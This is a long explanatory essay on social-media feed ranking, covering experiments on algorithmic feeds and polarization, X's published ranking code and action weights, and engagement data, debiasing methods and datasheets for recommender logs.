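Ranking may affect political attitudes even if switching to a chronological feed doesn't, because the switch adds some harmful material while removing other kinds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, made a narrower change to feeds on X. Their study, which appeared in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to intercept each participant's feed. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and marked any post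 that contained at least four.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, with altered feeds for the last seven days. In one part, the extension moved the marked posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. Participants then rated supporters of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than the control group did. In the other part, the extension added marked posts, and the ratings fell by 2.48 degrees. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result), but the two changes had opposite effects, which makes the results more credible.

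People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, though Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment. About 74% of all participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so researchers would probably have missed the result if they had relied on asking users how ranking affects them.

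*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election, with 9,386 people in the analysis. One ranking raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning and lowered posts containing insults or moral outrage. Another added news from 95 sources with varied political leanings.

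Across all five, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.11 measures only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

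Some of the other results would have been hard to predict from even a complete description of the five rankings. Adding news reduced polarization but didn't significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

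These experiments are also limited by retrieval, because an extension can rearrange the posts a platform has already chosen but can't reach the ones it left out. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to this kind of research, lists researchers' shrinking access to the pool of candidate posts as a challenge. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Both limits probably make the measured effects smaller than those a platform could produce.

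### How the feed changes its own inputs

A feed can affect people after they stop using its algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the experiment tested turning the algorithm both on and off.

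Among people who had used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither change significantly affected partisanship or polarization.

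To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that participants would see on each feed.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
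| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched to the algorithm also started following more conservative activists, and those follows carried over to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This would help explain why turning the algorithm off does so little. It may also help explain the earlier result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants were already using algorithmic feeds before the trial.

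The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected how they reacted. The data on followed accounts cover only about half the participants. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers, and their results describe X as it was in summer 2023.

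Past exposure also enters the ranking model more directly. The inputs Meta lists for Explore include how many people have already seen a post there, which depends partly on earlier rankings. This kind of loop can amplify small differences. Narayanan suggests that a post only 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times the reach. If the advantage multiplied in every round of recommendations, that would take about 48 rounds, since 1.1<sup>48</sup> is roughly 97.

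People adapt their posts to what spreads. Narayanan reports that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour interaction between friends and family, posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead. Fox News had long used divisive posts to attract comments, and a former social media producer there said, "We would intentionally post content that would be divisive." Any explainer would correctly identify the reasons such posts can score well, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had written them to do so.

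Clementson uses this effect on authors to reconcile the Meta and X experiments, since a feed can change what people post even if its readers' beliefs stay the same for three months. Experiments on a few thousand users can't detect that change in posting, because an author whose audience is almost entirely outside the experiment has no reason to write differently.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, because people would then have a reason to post constructively. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Posters might also learn to imitate whatever a language model classifies as compassionate without becoming less divisive.

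### Is the mathematics the hard part?

Narayanan argues that ranking algorithms are simple to understand but their social effects are not. Companies keep some details secret, but he compares them to car manufacturers, which also have secrets even though people understand how cars work. He regards a social media platform as a complex system, whose overall behaviour doesn't follow obviously from its parts. In road traffic, for instance, adding a road can slow everyone down. He wrote in 2023 that researchers were not close to being able to fully observe and explain the feedback loops on these platforms.

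Even a company with all the data can misjudge an effect. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. Most tests are much shorter, because platforms change too quickly for companies to wait that long.

Narayanan's claim that the algorithms are simple holds for their general design but not for individual predictions. The later experiments mostly support his view of the social effects. However, they somewhat weaken his claim that engineers have very little control over those effects, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's attitudes in both intended directions.

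Some parts of the system outside the model also make explanation easier. If Instagram shows a post because the user follows its author, "from an account you follow" is a true reason that needs no analysis of embeddings. Explore's retrieval stage could provide similar reasons, such as "you have engaged with this author before", if Instagram recorded which method found each post. Meta lists personalized PageRank among the methods for that stage. For this type of calculation, PRINCE can find a provably smallest set of the user's past actions whose deletion would change the top recommendation. Someone would have to adapt it to explain a list of 1,500 candidates instead of a single recommendation.

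Reasons like these are incomplete. "From an account you follow" explains why a post was eligible, but not why it appeared above posts from other followed accounts. It also doesn't show whether the algorithm introduced the user to the account, as it did for some people in the X experiment. But a user can easily check whether they follow the account, and can unfollow it to stop its posts from appearing for that reason.

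## What did X's publication of its ranking code and weights reveal?

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender system's code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Since August 2026 the public code has included X's action weights, so an outsider who knew the predicted reactions to a post could calculate its score, but those predictions come from a trained model that X has kept private.

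### Four releases

Twitter published the first version of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute identified it as a standard system for predicting engagement, released without the trained models or the engagement data they learn from. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* added that key parameters and lists of inputs were missing. *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported critics' view that nobody could understand the code without the missing data.

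In the main code Twitter published, every action weight had a default value of zero, but Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found more informative values in a readme file that Twitter had also published. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, and a reply 75 if the post's author answered it. Sources disagree about the weight of an ordinary reply. CSMaP says it equals 27 retweets, while *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives it a weight of 13.5, which equals 27 likes.

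Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, promised to keep this code current. Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X had never updated it. Musk said X had switched to a new system in November 2025, meaning the public code was for a system X no longer used.

X published code for the new system on 20 January 2026. It contained about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The readme for the ranking model, *Phoenix* (2026), described its contents as example code. X had removed the action weights from this release "for security reasons". Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next large one came sixteen weeks later.

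That release, on 15 May, let people run retrieval and ranking together on their own computers. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the readme from Musk's AI company, xAI, lists a small trained version of the ranking model, a set of content classifiers called Grox, and the code that places ads in the feed. It gives the scoring formula but not the numbers used in it.

The release of 13 August was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), it contained the action weights, the rules for hiding posts, and the code X uses to train and run its ranking model. X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of real engagement data. *What's missing* (2026) lists omissions including the live model's trained parameters, the ad auction, and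 several cutoffs that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

| Release | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code of the old system, with action weights in a readme | Trained models, data, many parameters |
| January 2026 | Outline of the new system | Action weights, trained model, data |
| May 2026 | Runnable pipeline, small trained model, classifiers | Action weights, live model, data |
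| August 2026 | Action weights, visibility rules, training code | Live model, data, classifier instructions, ad auction |

This time X has kept updating the code. In early December, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* described a release that changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines.

### From thousands of inputs to one history

The 2023 system depended on features, which are inputs that engineers define by hand. It started with roughly 1,500 posts per request and looked up about 6,000 features for each post, according to *X Algorithm System Diagram*. These features included the post's age and language and the author's number of followers. Trained models then turned the features into predictions.

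The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. xAI adapted it from Grok-1, a language model whose code it had already released. Phoenix receives a list of the user's past actions, such as likes, replies and shares, along with the candidate posts. It uses their identification numbers to look up their embeddings in large tables. Its layers then calculate how much each past action should count when predicting how the user will react to a particular candidate.

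xAI says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. This makes the code shorter and easier to follow, but it also removes clues. A reader of the 2023 code could see that the system looked up an author's follower count, though not whether a high count helped or hurt. Phoenix may have learned to favour large accounts from the way people react to them, and no line of its code would mention followers.

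In symbols, the model calculates

$$P(a\mid u,p)=f_\theta(a,h_u,p)$$

where *h*<sub>u</sub> is the history of user *u*, and *θ* stands for the parameters that training has set. X has published *f*, the sequence of calculations, but not the *θ* that its live model uses. Two versions of Phoenix could have identical code and opposite preferences, one predicting more replies to angry posts and the other fewer.

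John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the new system is more opaque than the old one, even to X's own engineers. He is probably right, though the change is easy to exaggerate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's reading of the code shows that the 2023 system already ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the new one does, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that it used actual numbers of likes and shares. The larger difference is that the new system, unlike the old one, lacks named inputs.

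Code can still reveal that an input exists. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found a step in the May release that supplies a guess at the user's gender. An auditor would want to know about that, although measuring its effect on anyone's feed would require tests on the live system.

X's own engineers may find some predictions easier to explain than before. Phoenix works from a list of past actions, and methods such as LXR produce explanations by deleting past actions. Phoenix also assesses each candidate separately, so an engineer can study one post's probabilities without reconstructing the posts it competed with. Retrieval is harder to explain this way because, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it combines the user's recent history with a learned embedding of that user. Deleting an old like from the history wouldn't remove what it had already contributed to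 the embedding.

Outsiders can try the same methods on the small model from May, which has two layers and takes up about 3 GB. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company. But the model that ranks people's feeds is larger, and even equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, so an explanation of the small model may not apply to it. Training a new copy on the synthetic data would only show what Phoenix learns from invented users.

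Two complaints that researchers made about the January release therefore still hold. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model can learn a bias from its data that isn't visible in its code. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, said, "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm".

### A score with X's own weights

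Antipov lists the weights in the August code. These are the main ones:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix has assessed two posts for the same user. The probabilities here are invented, and the example uses only four of the reactions.

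| Reaction | Probability for post A | Adds to A's score | Probability for post B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.01 | 0.0500 |
| Copy the link | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.004 | 0.0800 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.00004 | −0.0094 |
| **Total** | | **0.0966** | | **0.1406** |

Post B ranks first, mainly because the user is more likely to copy its link. If X cut the weight for copied links from 20 to 2, A would score 0.0786 and B 0.0686. The order would reverse without any change in the predictions, as with the flood video and the cake photo.

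The table also shows why the weights alone don't reveal which reactions affect a post's score most. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, but in post A both add 0.05 to the score, because a reply is a tenth as probable. JOPR notes that X's engineers chose larger weights for rarer reactions partly so that those reactions would affect the score at all. Finding out whether likes or replies matter more in practice would require the typical probabilities, which come from the unreleased model.

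Real scores have many more terms. JOPR counts about sixty predictions, some of which are amounts rather than probabilities. Each second that the model predicts the user will spend on a post adds 0.004, so a predicted 15 seconds adds 0.06, more than the likes contribute to post A. Other predictions have a weight of zero, so they have no effect unless someone changes it. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading. Mick found that the December code includes a prediction of whether people finish a video, with a weight of zero.

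By December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "Not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72. The weights of copied links and reports had not changed since August. Post B would still rank first with the new like weight, but by less (0.1490 to 0.1174).

One weight depends on the user's relationship with the author. If they follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post counts 20 instead of 5. That would raise post A from 0.0966 to 0.2466, well ahead of B. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained why in an 18 August post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He said the company had realised that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, so it gave predicted replies more weight when the post came from a friend. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the code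 adds 15 to the usual 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

### One report and 468 likes

Within hours of the August release, people were misreading the weights. Many users divided the size of the report weight (234) by that of the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post."

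The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the user looking at the feed will react in that way, not by the number of reports or likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to explain this. According to Antipov, they wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. In post A it is exactly a thousand times less likely, and the predicted report subtracts 0.0234 while the predicted like adds 0.05. So on average, predicted reports cancel less than half of what predicted likes add.

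An actual report can affect the score indirectly, because it becomes training data. Suppose someone reports post A, and the model then raises the predicted probability of a report from 0.0001 to 0.0003 for users who behave like that person. The score for those users falls from 0.0966 to 0.0498, while the score for users with different habits may hardly change.

X's comments in the code also say that a report affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together shouldn't be able to lower the post's ranking this way. JOPR adds that such a campaign might still work through X's moderation systems, which the scoring formula doesn't cover.

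The mistake spread quickly partly because hardly anyone reads the code. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) reports that the code is 370,523 lines long and that X's chatbot wrote the most widely shared summary. JOPR and Mick also used AI to read the code. Careful summaries can disagree too. Antipov reports that the system drops posts older than 48 hours, whereas JOPR found different age limits for different sources of posts and considers a single cutoff too simple.

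### The rules around the model

Despite xAI's remark about heuristics, the August code contains many rules that people wrote by hand. JOPR describes several that change a post's score after the system has added up the weighted predictions:

- The system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction.
- An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. The share never falls below 25%.
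- One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around place 15 or 16.
- A final step separates posts that resemble each other.

If post B is the second post by its author, its score falls from 0.1406 to 0.0879, and post A ranks first. X could explain that reversal accurately to anyone in one sentence, without analyzing Phoenix. These rules are the part of the feed that publication has made much easier to understand.

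JOPR also found a rule that may explain why some people think their feedback does nothing. After building a feed, the system can keep up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes. Someone who taps "Not interested" and immediately refreshes may therefore get posts that the model scored before the tap.

Separate rules decide whether a user may see a post, and they are stricter for recommended posts. Following an author removes 26 of the checks. Some of the spam filters are designed to catch as much as possible, so they wrongly block more posts. X accepts these mistakes for strangers' posts but not for posts from accounts the user follows. A post can therefore keep getting likes from the author's followers while a filter blocks it for everyone else.

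Onyx Digital Intelligence found policy decisions in these rules that X's announcement hadn't mentioned. The check for coordinated spam in replies doesn't cover threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, or replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and their officials. There may be good reasons for these exemptions, but people outside X can now see and debate them.

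X withheld the instructions that tell a language model what to treat as coordinated spam, according to a note in the code, to make the system harder to game. The concern is reasonable, since spammers could test their messages against the instructions before posting them. But an author whose reply is labeled as spam can't find out which criteria the model applied. The public code shows only how the system handles the label. Several fixed checks can override it, and if none does, the system sets the reply's ranking score to zero.

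### What authors can see in Under the Hood

Alongside the August code, X began testing a page called Under the Hood, where users can learn about visibility-limiting labels on their own account and posts. Social Media Today reported that X said it wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach. Roboin Blog (2026) tried the page and found that X had opened it only to a small group. Users needed an account at least a year old and 10 or more posts in the previous month. They could download a file of totals for that month.

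This partly answers the question of why so few people saw the flood video. A file showing labels would suggest that a filter was involved, although monthly totals may not show whether it affected that video. A file with no labels would leave other explanations open, since no label is produced when retrieval misses a video for most users, when its predicted reactions are low, or when other posts score higher. Any of these may have happened to the flood video. The page also offers no explanation of why a post appears in a reader's feed.

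The system may have demoted an author's replies even if the author's file is empty. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* examined the reply code more closely and found that some accounts are exempt from the label but not from the demotion. The system can set their reply's ranking score to zero without recording a label, so Under the Hood would have nothing to report.

### Does the public code match the live system?

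Social Media Today reported that on 15 July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app runs it. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* noted that this would answer the common complaint that companies publish one version of their code and run another. No reviewer appears to have published a confirmation. Onyx Digital Intelligence, which read the August code directly, says nobody outside X can check whether the app runs the published code without the live model's parameters.

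There is no strong evidence that the August code was false, and a company inventing code for publicity would probably have left out an exemption for government accounts. But some of the settings may not apply to every user. Antipov notes that some values for promoting small authors depend on the user's experimental group. Mick found that the December code looks up labels for posts that fish for replies, which should stop those posts from earning points for predicted replies. The final switch that would put this into effect isn't in the public code, and Mick guesses that it is on but can't confirm it.

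The live system can also change between releases. In July, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a recommendation fault that may have filled feeds with material from sources users didn't follow. The latest large release was then two months old.

Outsiders can test some of the simpler rules. For example, they could have automated accounts follow one prolific author and check whether that author's later posts fall down the feed as the multipliers predict. A match would support that rule, though many different ranking models would produce the same pattern. If the posts didn't fall as predicted, the public code would be wrong or incomplete.

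A proper check would need X's help. Reviewers could take a sample of real feed requests, run the public code on them with the live model's parameters, and compare the results with the feeds people received. They would have to repeat the check regularly, since X changed the weight of "Not interested" four times between August and early December.

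## What can be explained before training, from the data?

X has published the code that trains its ranking model, but only made-up engagement data to run it on, so outsiders can't see what data the real model learned from. A platform could describe much of that data without releasing anyone's records. Before training starts, its engineers know which reactions they log and whose, what they have filtered out, and which reaction they will treat as a sign that the user wanted the post. Most research still focuses on explaining finished models, according to *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers.

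### From a log to a training example

*Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes an engagement log released by the Russian technology company Yandex, with 4.79 billion interactions between 1 million users of its music service and 9.39 million tracks. The log contains listens, which researchers call implicit feedback because the listener hasn't stated an opinion. It also contains explicit feedback, which is likes, dislikes and cancellations of either. A flag separates what users did on their own from what they did after a recommendation, so a reader can estimate how much of the data an earlier recommender helped to produce.

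Engineers and researchers rarely train on a whole log. *FINALLY* (2026), a thesis about choosing datasets, cites evidence that recommender researchers often use pruned versions. The shopping logs in *Cross-Representation Knowledge Transfer for Improved Sequential Recommendations* (2026) keep only users and products with at least five interactions each. The same rule would remove newcomers and most posts by little-known authors from a social-media log. The training data would then contain no reactions to those posts, and testing the model on the same pruned log wouldn't reveal the problem.

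Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. A platform may want to keep people entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine which post to show someone next. Engineers need a measurable substitute. Choosing one means deciding, for example, whether it counts as success when a user watches 12 seconds of a 60-second video about a new cycle lane, posts an angry reply and scrolls on.

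| What the engineers count as success | Did this view succeed? |
|---|---|
| The user liked the video | No |
| The user replied | Yes |
| The user watched for at least 10 seconds | Yes |
| The user watched at least half | No |

The behaviour is the same in every row. A feed that predicts several reactions has the same problem, because someone still has to define each reaction and choose its action weight.

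### A datasheet for an engagement log

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that training data come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers of electronic components publish to list each part's characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They want people to write the answers by hand, partly to make a dataset's creators think about what they are doing.

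The table adapts some of the questions to a feed. The answers are invented.

| Question | Possible answer | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| What does one record represent? | One post shown to one user, its place in the feed, and any reaction within a day | The log includes ignored posts, and engineers can correct for position |
| Is the log a sample? | It has every reaction, but only a tenth of the posts that got none | Reaction rates in the log are too high |
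| What is missing? | Posts that retrieval never found | The model has no evidence about how users would react to them |
| What did the team remove? | Suspected bots, and accounts with fewer than five reactions | The model may serve newcomers badly |
| What is the label? | Watching for at least 10 seconds | Shocked or angry viewing counts as interest |

Auditors need to know how the log was sampled, or they may greatly overestimate how often people react. If users react to 1% of posts and the log keeps all of those posts but only a tenth of the ones they ignored, the reaction rate in the log is about 9%.

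A datasheet could also have helped Mosnar and colleagues, who found that TikTok's records lacked the likes and follows of accounts that used only the website. If it had included a line on which apps and actions the log covers, they would have known this before they ran their bots.

For an outsider, the most useful entries cover collection, filtering and labels, but creators of public datasets tend to neglect them. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that they document intended uses best, followed by motivation, while the sections on collection and processing are the least complete and often empty. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) offers a more specific template for data from online platforms, with questions about possible errors at each step of the research.

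A platform could still fill in every section of a datasheet inaccurately. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. An auditor would need a sample of the raw log to check it or, as in the TikTok case, accounts with known behaviour whose records the auditor can request.

### Why raw clicks can teach the wrong order

Even an accurate log gives a distorted picture of what people like. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the data being observational. People react to posts that the system selected and ordered for them.

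Position bias arises because people look more often at posts near the top. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, use the standard model of it:

$$P(\text{click}\mid u,p,k)=P(\text{appeal}\mid u,p)\times P(\text{look}\mid k)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post and *k* is the post's place in the list. The model assumes that whether people look at a post depends only on its place. It also assumes that appeal, the chance that someone who looks will click, depends only on the user and the post. Suppose the log contains 1,000 showings of one post in first place and 1,000 of another in fifth.

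| | Post in first place | Post in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Users who look at it | 80% | 20% |
| Users who click | 8% | 4% |
| Appeal (clicks divided by looks) | 10% | 20% |
| Clicks in the log | 80 | 40 |
| Weight given to each click | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 200 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would learn that the post in first place is twice as appealing, when it is half as appealing. Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by giving each click the weight in the table. The weighted totals are the numbers of clicks the posts would have received if everyone had looked at them.

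The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurate the estimate of attention is. If people actually looked at fifth place 40% of the time, both posts would have an appeal of 10%. Above 40%, the order in the raw clicks would be correct.

The usual way to measure attention is to swap items at random and see how the clicks change, but companies are often reluctant to experiment on live traffic. Petrov and colleagues, who work for the travel site Viator, tried to measure attention without such experiments. They had a language model score how well each result matched the user's search, then compared the click rates of equally well-matched results in different positions. Viator shows its results in a grid, and in the second row the item at the right-hand edge got about 10% more attention than its neighbour. A rule that assumes attention falls steadily down the list would have missed this. In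 tests that used only past data, a ranker trained with their estimates matched the existing one on a standard measure and beat it by about 2% on a measure that emphasises lower-placed items.

People also ignore good posts for reasons other than position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) examines searches in which users don't click relevant results because they have already found enough. Ratings have a different bias, because people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the answers with ratings of items they had picked themselves. When people chose the items, they mostly rated things they liked, or things that were especially good or bad.

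Exposure bias is harder to correct. When the system never shows someone a post, the log contains no reaction, which is easy to mistake for a lack of interest. Weighting can't help, because zero clicks multiplied by any weight are still zero. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) states formally that the correction is unbiased only if every relevant item has some chance of being looked at. If retrieval never finds the flood video for people who don't follow its author, no analysis of the log can show how much they would have liked it. To find out, the platform would have to show the video to some of them at random, and a datasheet could report how often it shows posts this way.

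Popularity bias starts in the log too, because posts with many reactions supply more of the training data and so have more influence on the model. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls the result a bias only if the system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Suppose one post gets 30% of the reactions on a topic but then 50% of the recommendations. An analyst can find the 30% in the log before training, but not the 50%, because it depends on the model.

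### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Correcting for attention gives a better estimate of what people will click on, which may differ from what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the algorithm's choices matched users' own judgment.

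In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user first, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its choices made readers feel worse about the other party (0.17 standard deviations). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent would have been a misleading measure of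 what these users said they wanted from political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers about what they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so ranking by people's stated preferences has drawbacks too.

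The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at only one moment. It also can't isolate the effect of choosing engagement as the label, because the two feeds differed in other ways. For example, one consisted entirely of recent tweets from followed accounts.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, looks at different reactions separately. The study recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked about their personal values. A language model labelled the posts in their feeds for 19 values, such as tradition and caring. The values in posts from followed accounts tended to match users' own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with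 users' own. The table compares users' own values with those in the posts they reacted to and those the algorithm promoted.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

A repost seems to be a fairly good sign that a post reflects the user's values, but a reply is almost no indication of this. Epstein and colleagues suspect that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and that X's algorithm shows them more such posts as a result. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual reactions cover only 961 reactions by 149 people. Still, an engineer who labels a reply as a success is making a doubtful assumption about what replies mean, and a datasheet would at least make that assumption public.

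Platforms also use survey answers and "show less" clicks, but most people rarely give either, so engagement is still the main signal. Deciding how to combine these signals into a training target is part of building the model.

### Predicting a recommender's performance from its data

Some researchers have tried to use simple facts about a dataset to predict how well a recommender will work on it. Adomavicius and Zhang (2012), in *Impact of data characteristics on recommender systems performance*, took many samples with different properties from rating datasets and ran several recommenders on each. They used regression to relate accuracy to the size and shape of the data, the distribution of ratings among users and items, and the rating values.

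Deldjoo, Bellogin and Di Noia (2021), in *Explaining Recommender Systems Fairness and Accuracy through the Lens of Data Characteristics*, extended the method to fairness, which they measured as the gap in accuracy between groups of users, such as men and women. They drew 600 samples from each of three datasets and ran 13 recommenders on every sample, for a total of 23,400 simulations. For each recommender they fitted

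$$y=\theta_0+\sum_{c}\theta_c x_c+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the accuracy or the gap on one sample, *x*<sub>c</sub> is a property of that sample, such as the number of ratings per user, *θ*<sub>c</sub> is the estimated effect of that property, and *ε* is what the properties don't explain. The table shows the share of the variation that the properties explained for three of the recommenders. BPR, the most accurate, learns to rank items a user has interacted with above items they haven't.

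| Recommender | Accuracy, MovieLens | Accuracy, BookCrossing | Fairness, MovieLens | Fairness, BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 93% | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Similar items | 87% | 63% | 26% | 2% |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 88% | 72% | 39% | 4% |

On the MovieLens film ratings, the number of ratings per user alone accounted for 66% of the variation in BPR's accuracy. The book ratings in BookCrossing are much sparser, and BPR was barely accurate on any of the samples, which left less variation for a regression to explain. The BookCrossing regressions also used six properties instead of eleven, because the others overlapped too much.

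Fairness was harder to explain in every case. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that overall properties of the data hide differences between men and women. Calculating these properties separately for each group raised the best result on MovieLens only from 44% to 47%. A platform that published only the overall size and density of its log would therefore give a regulator little idea of whether its recommender treated men and women equally well.

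Later studies added more properties. *A Topology-aware Analysis of Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2023) included features of the network connecting users to items, and explained more than 95% of the variation in most of its tests. But *Explaining the Performance of Collaborative Filtering Methods With Optimal Data Characteristics* (2023) objects that researchers keep adding properties to raise this figure instead of looking for the few that matter. The high figures also come from samples of the same dataset, so they're weak evidence about a different platform. *From Variability to Stability* (2024) compared 30 separate datasets and found that recommenders tend to do better on denser ones, a more modest but more general result.

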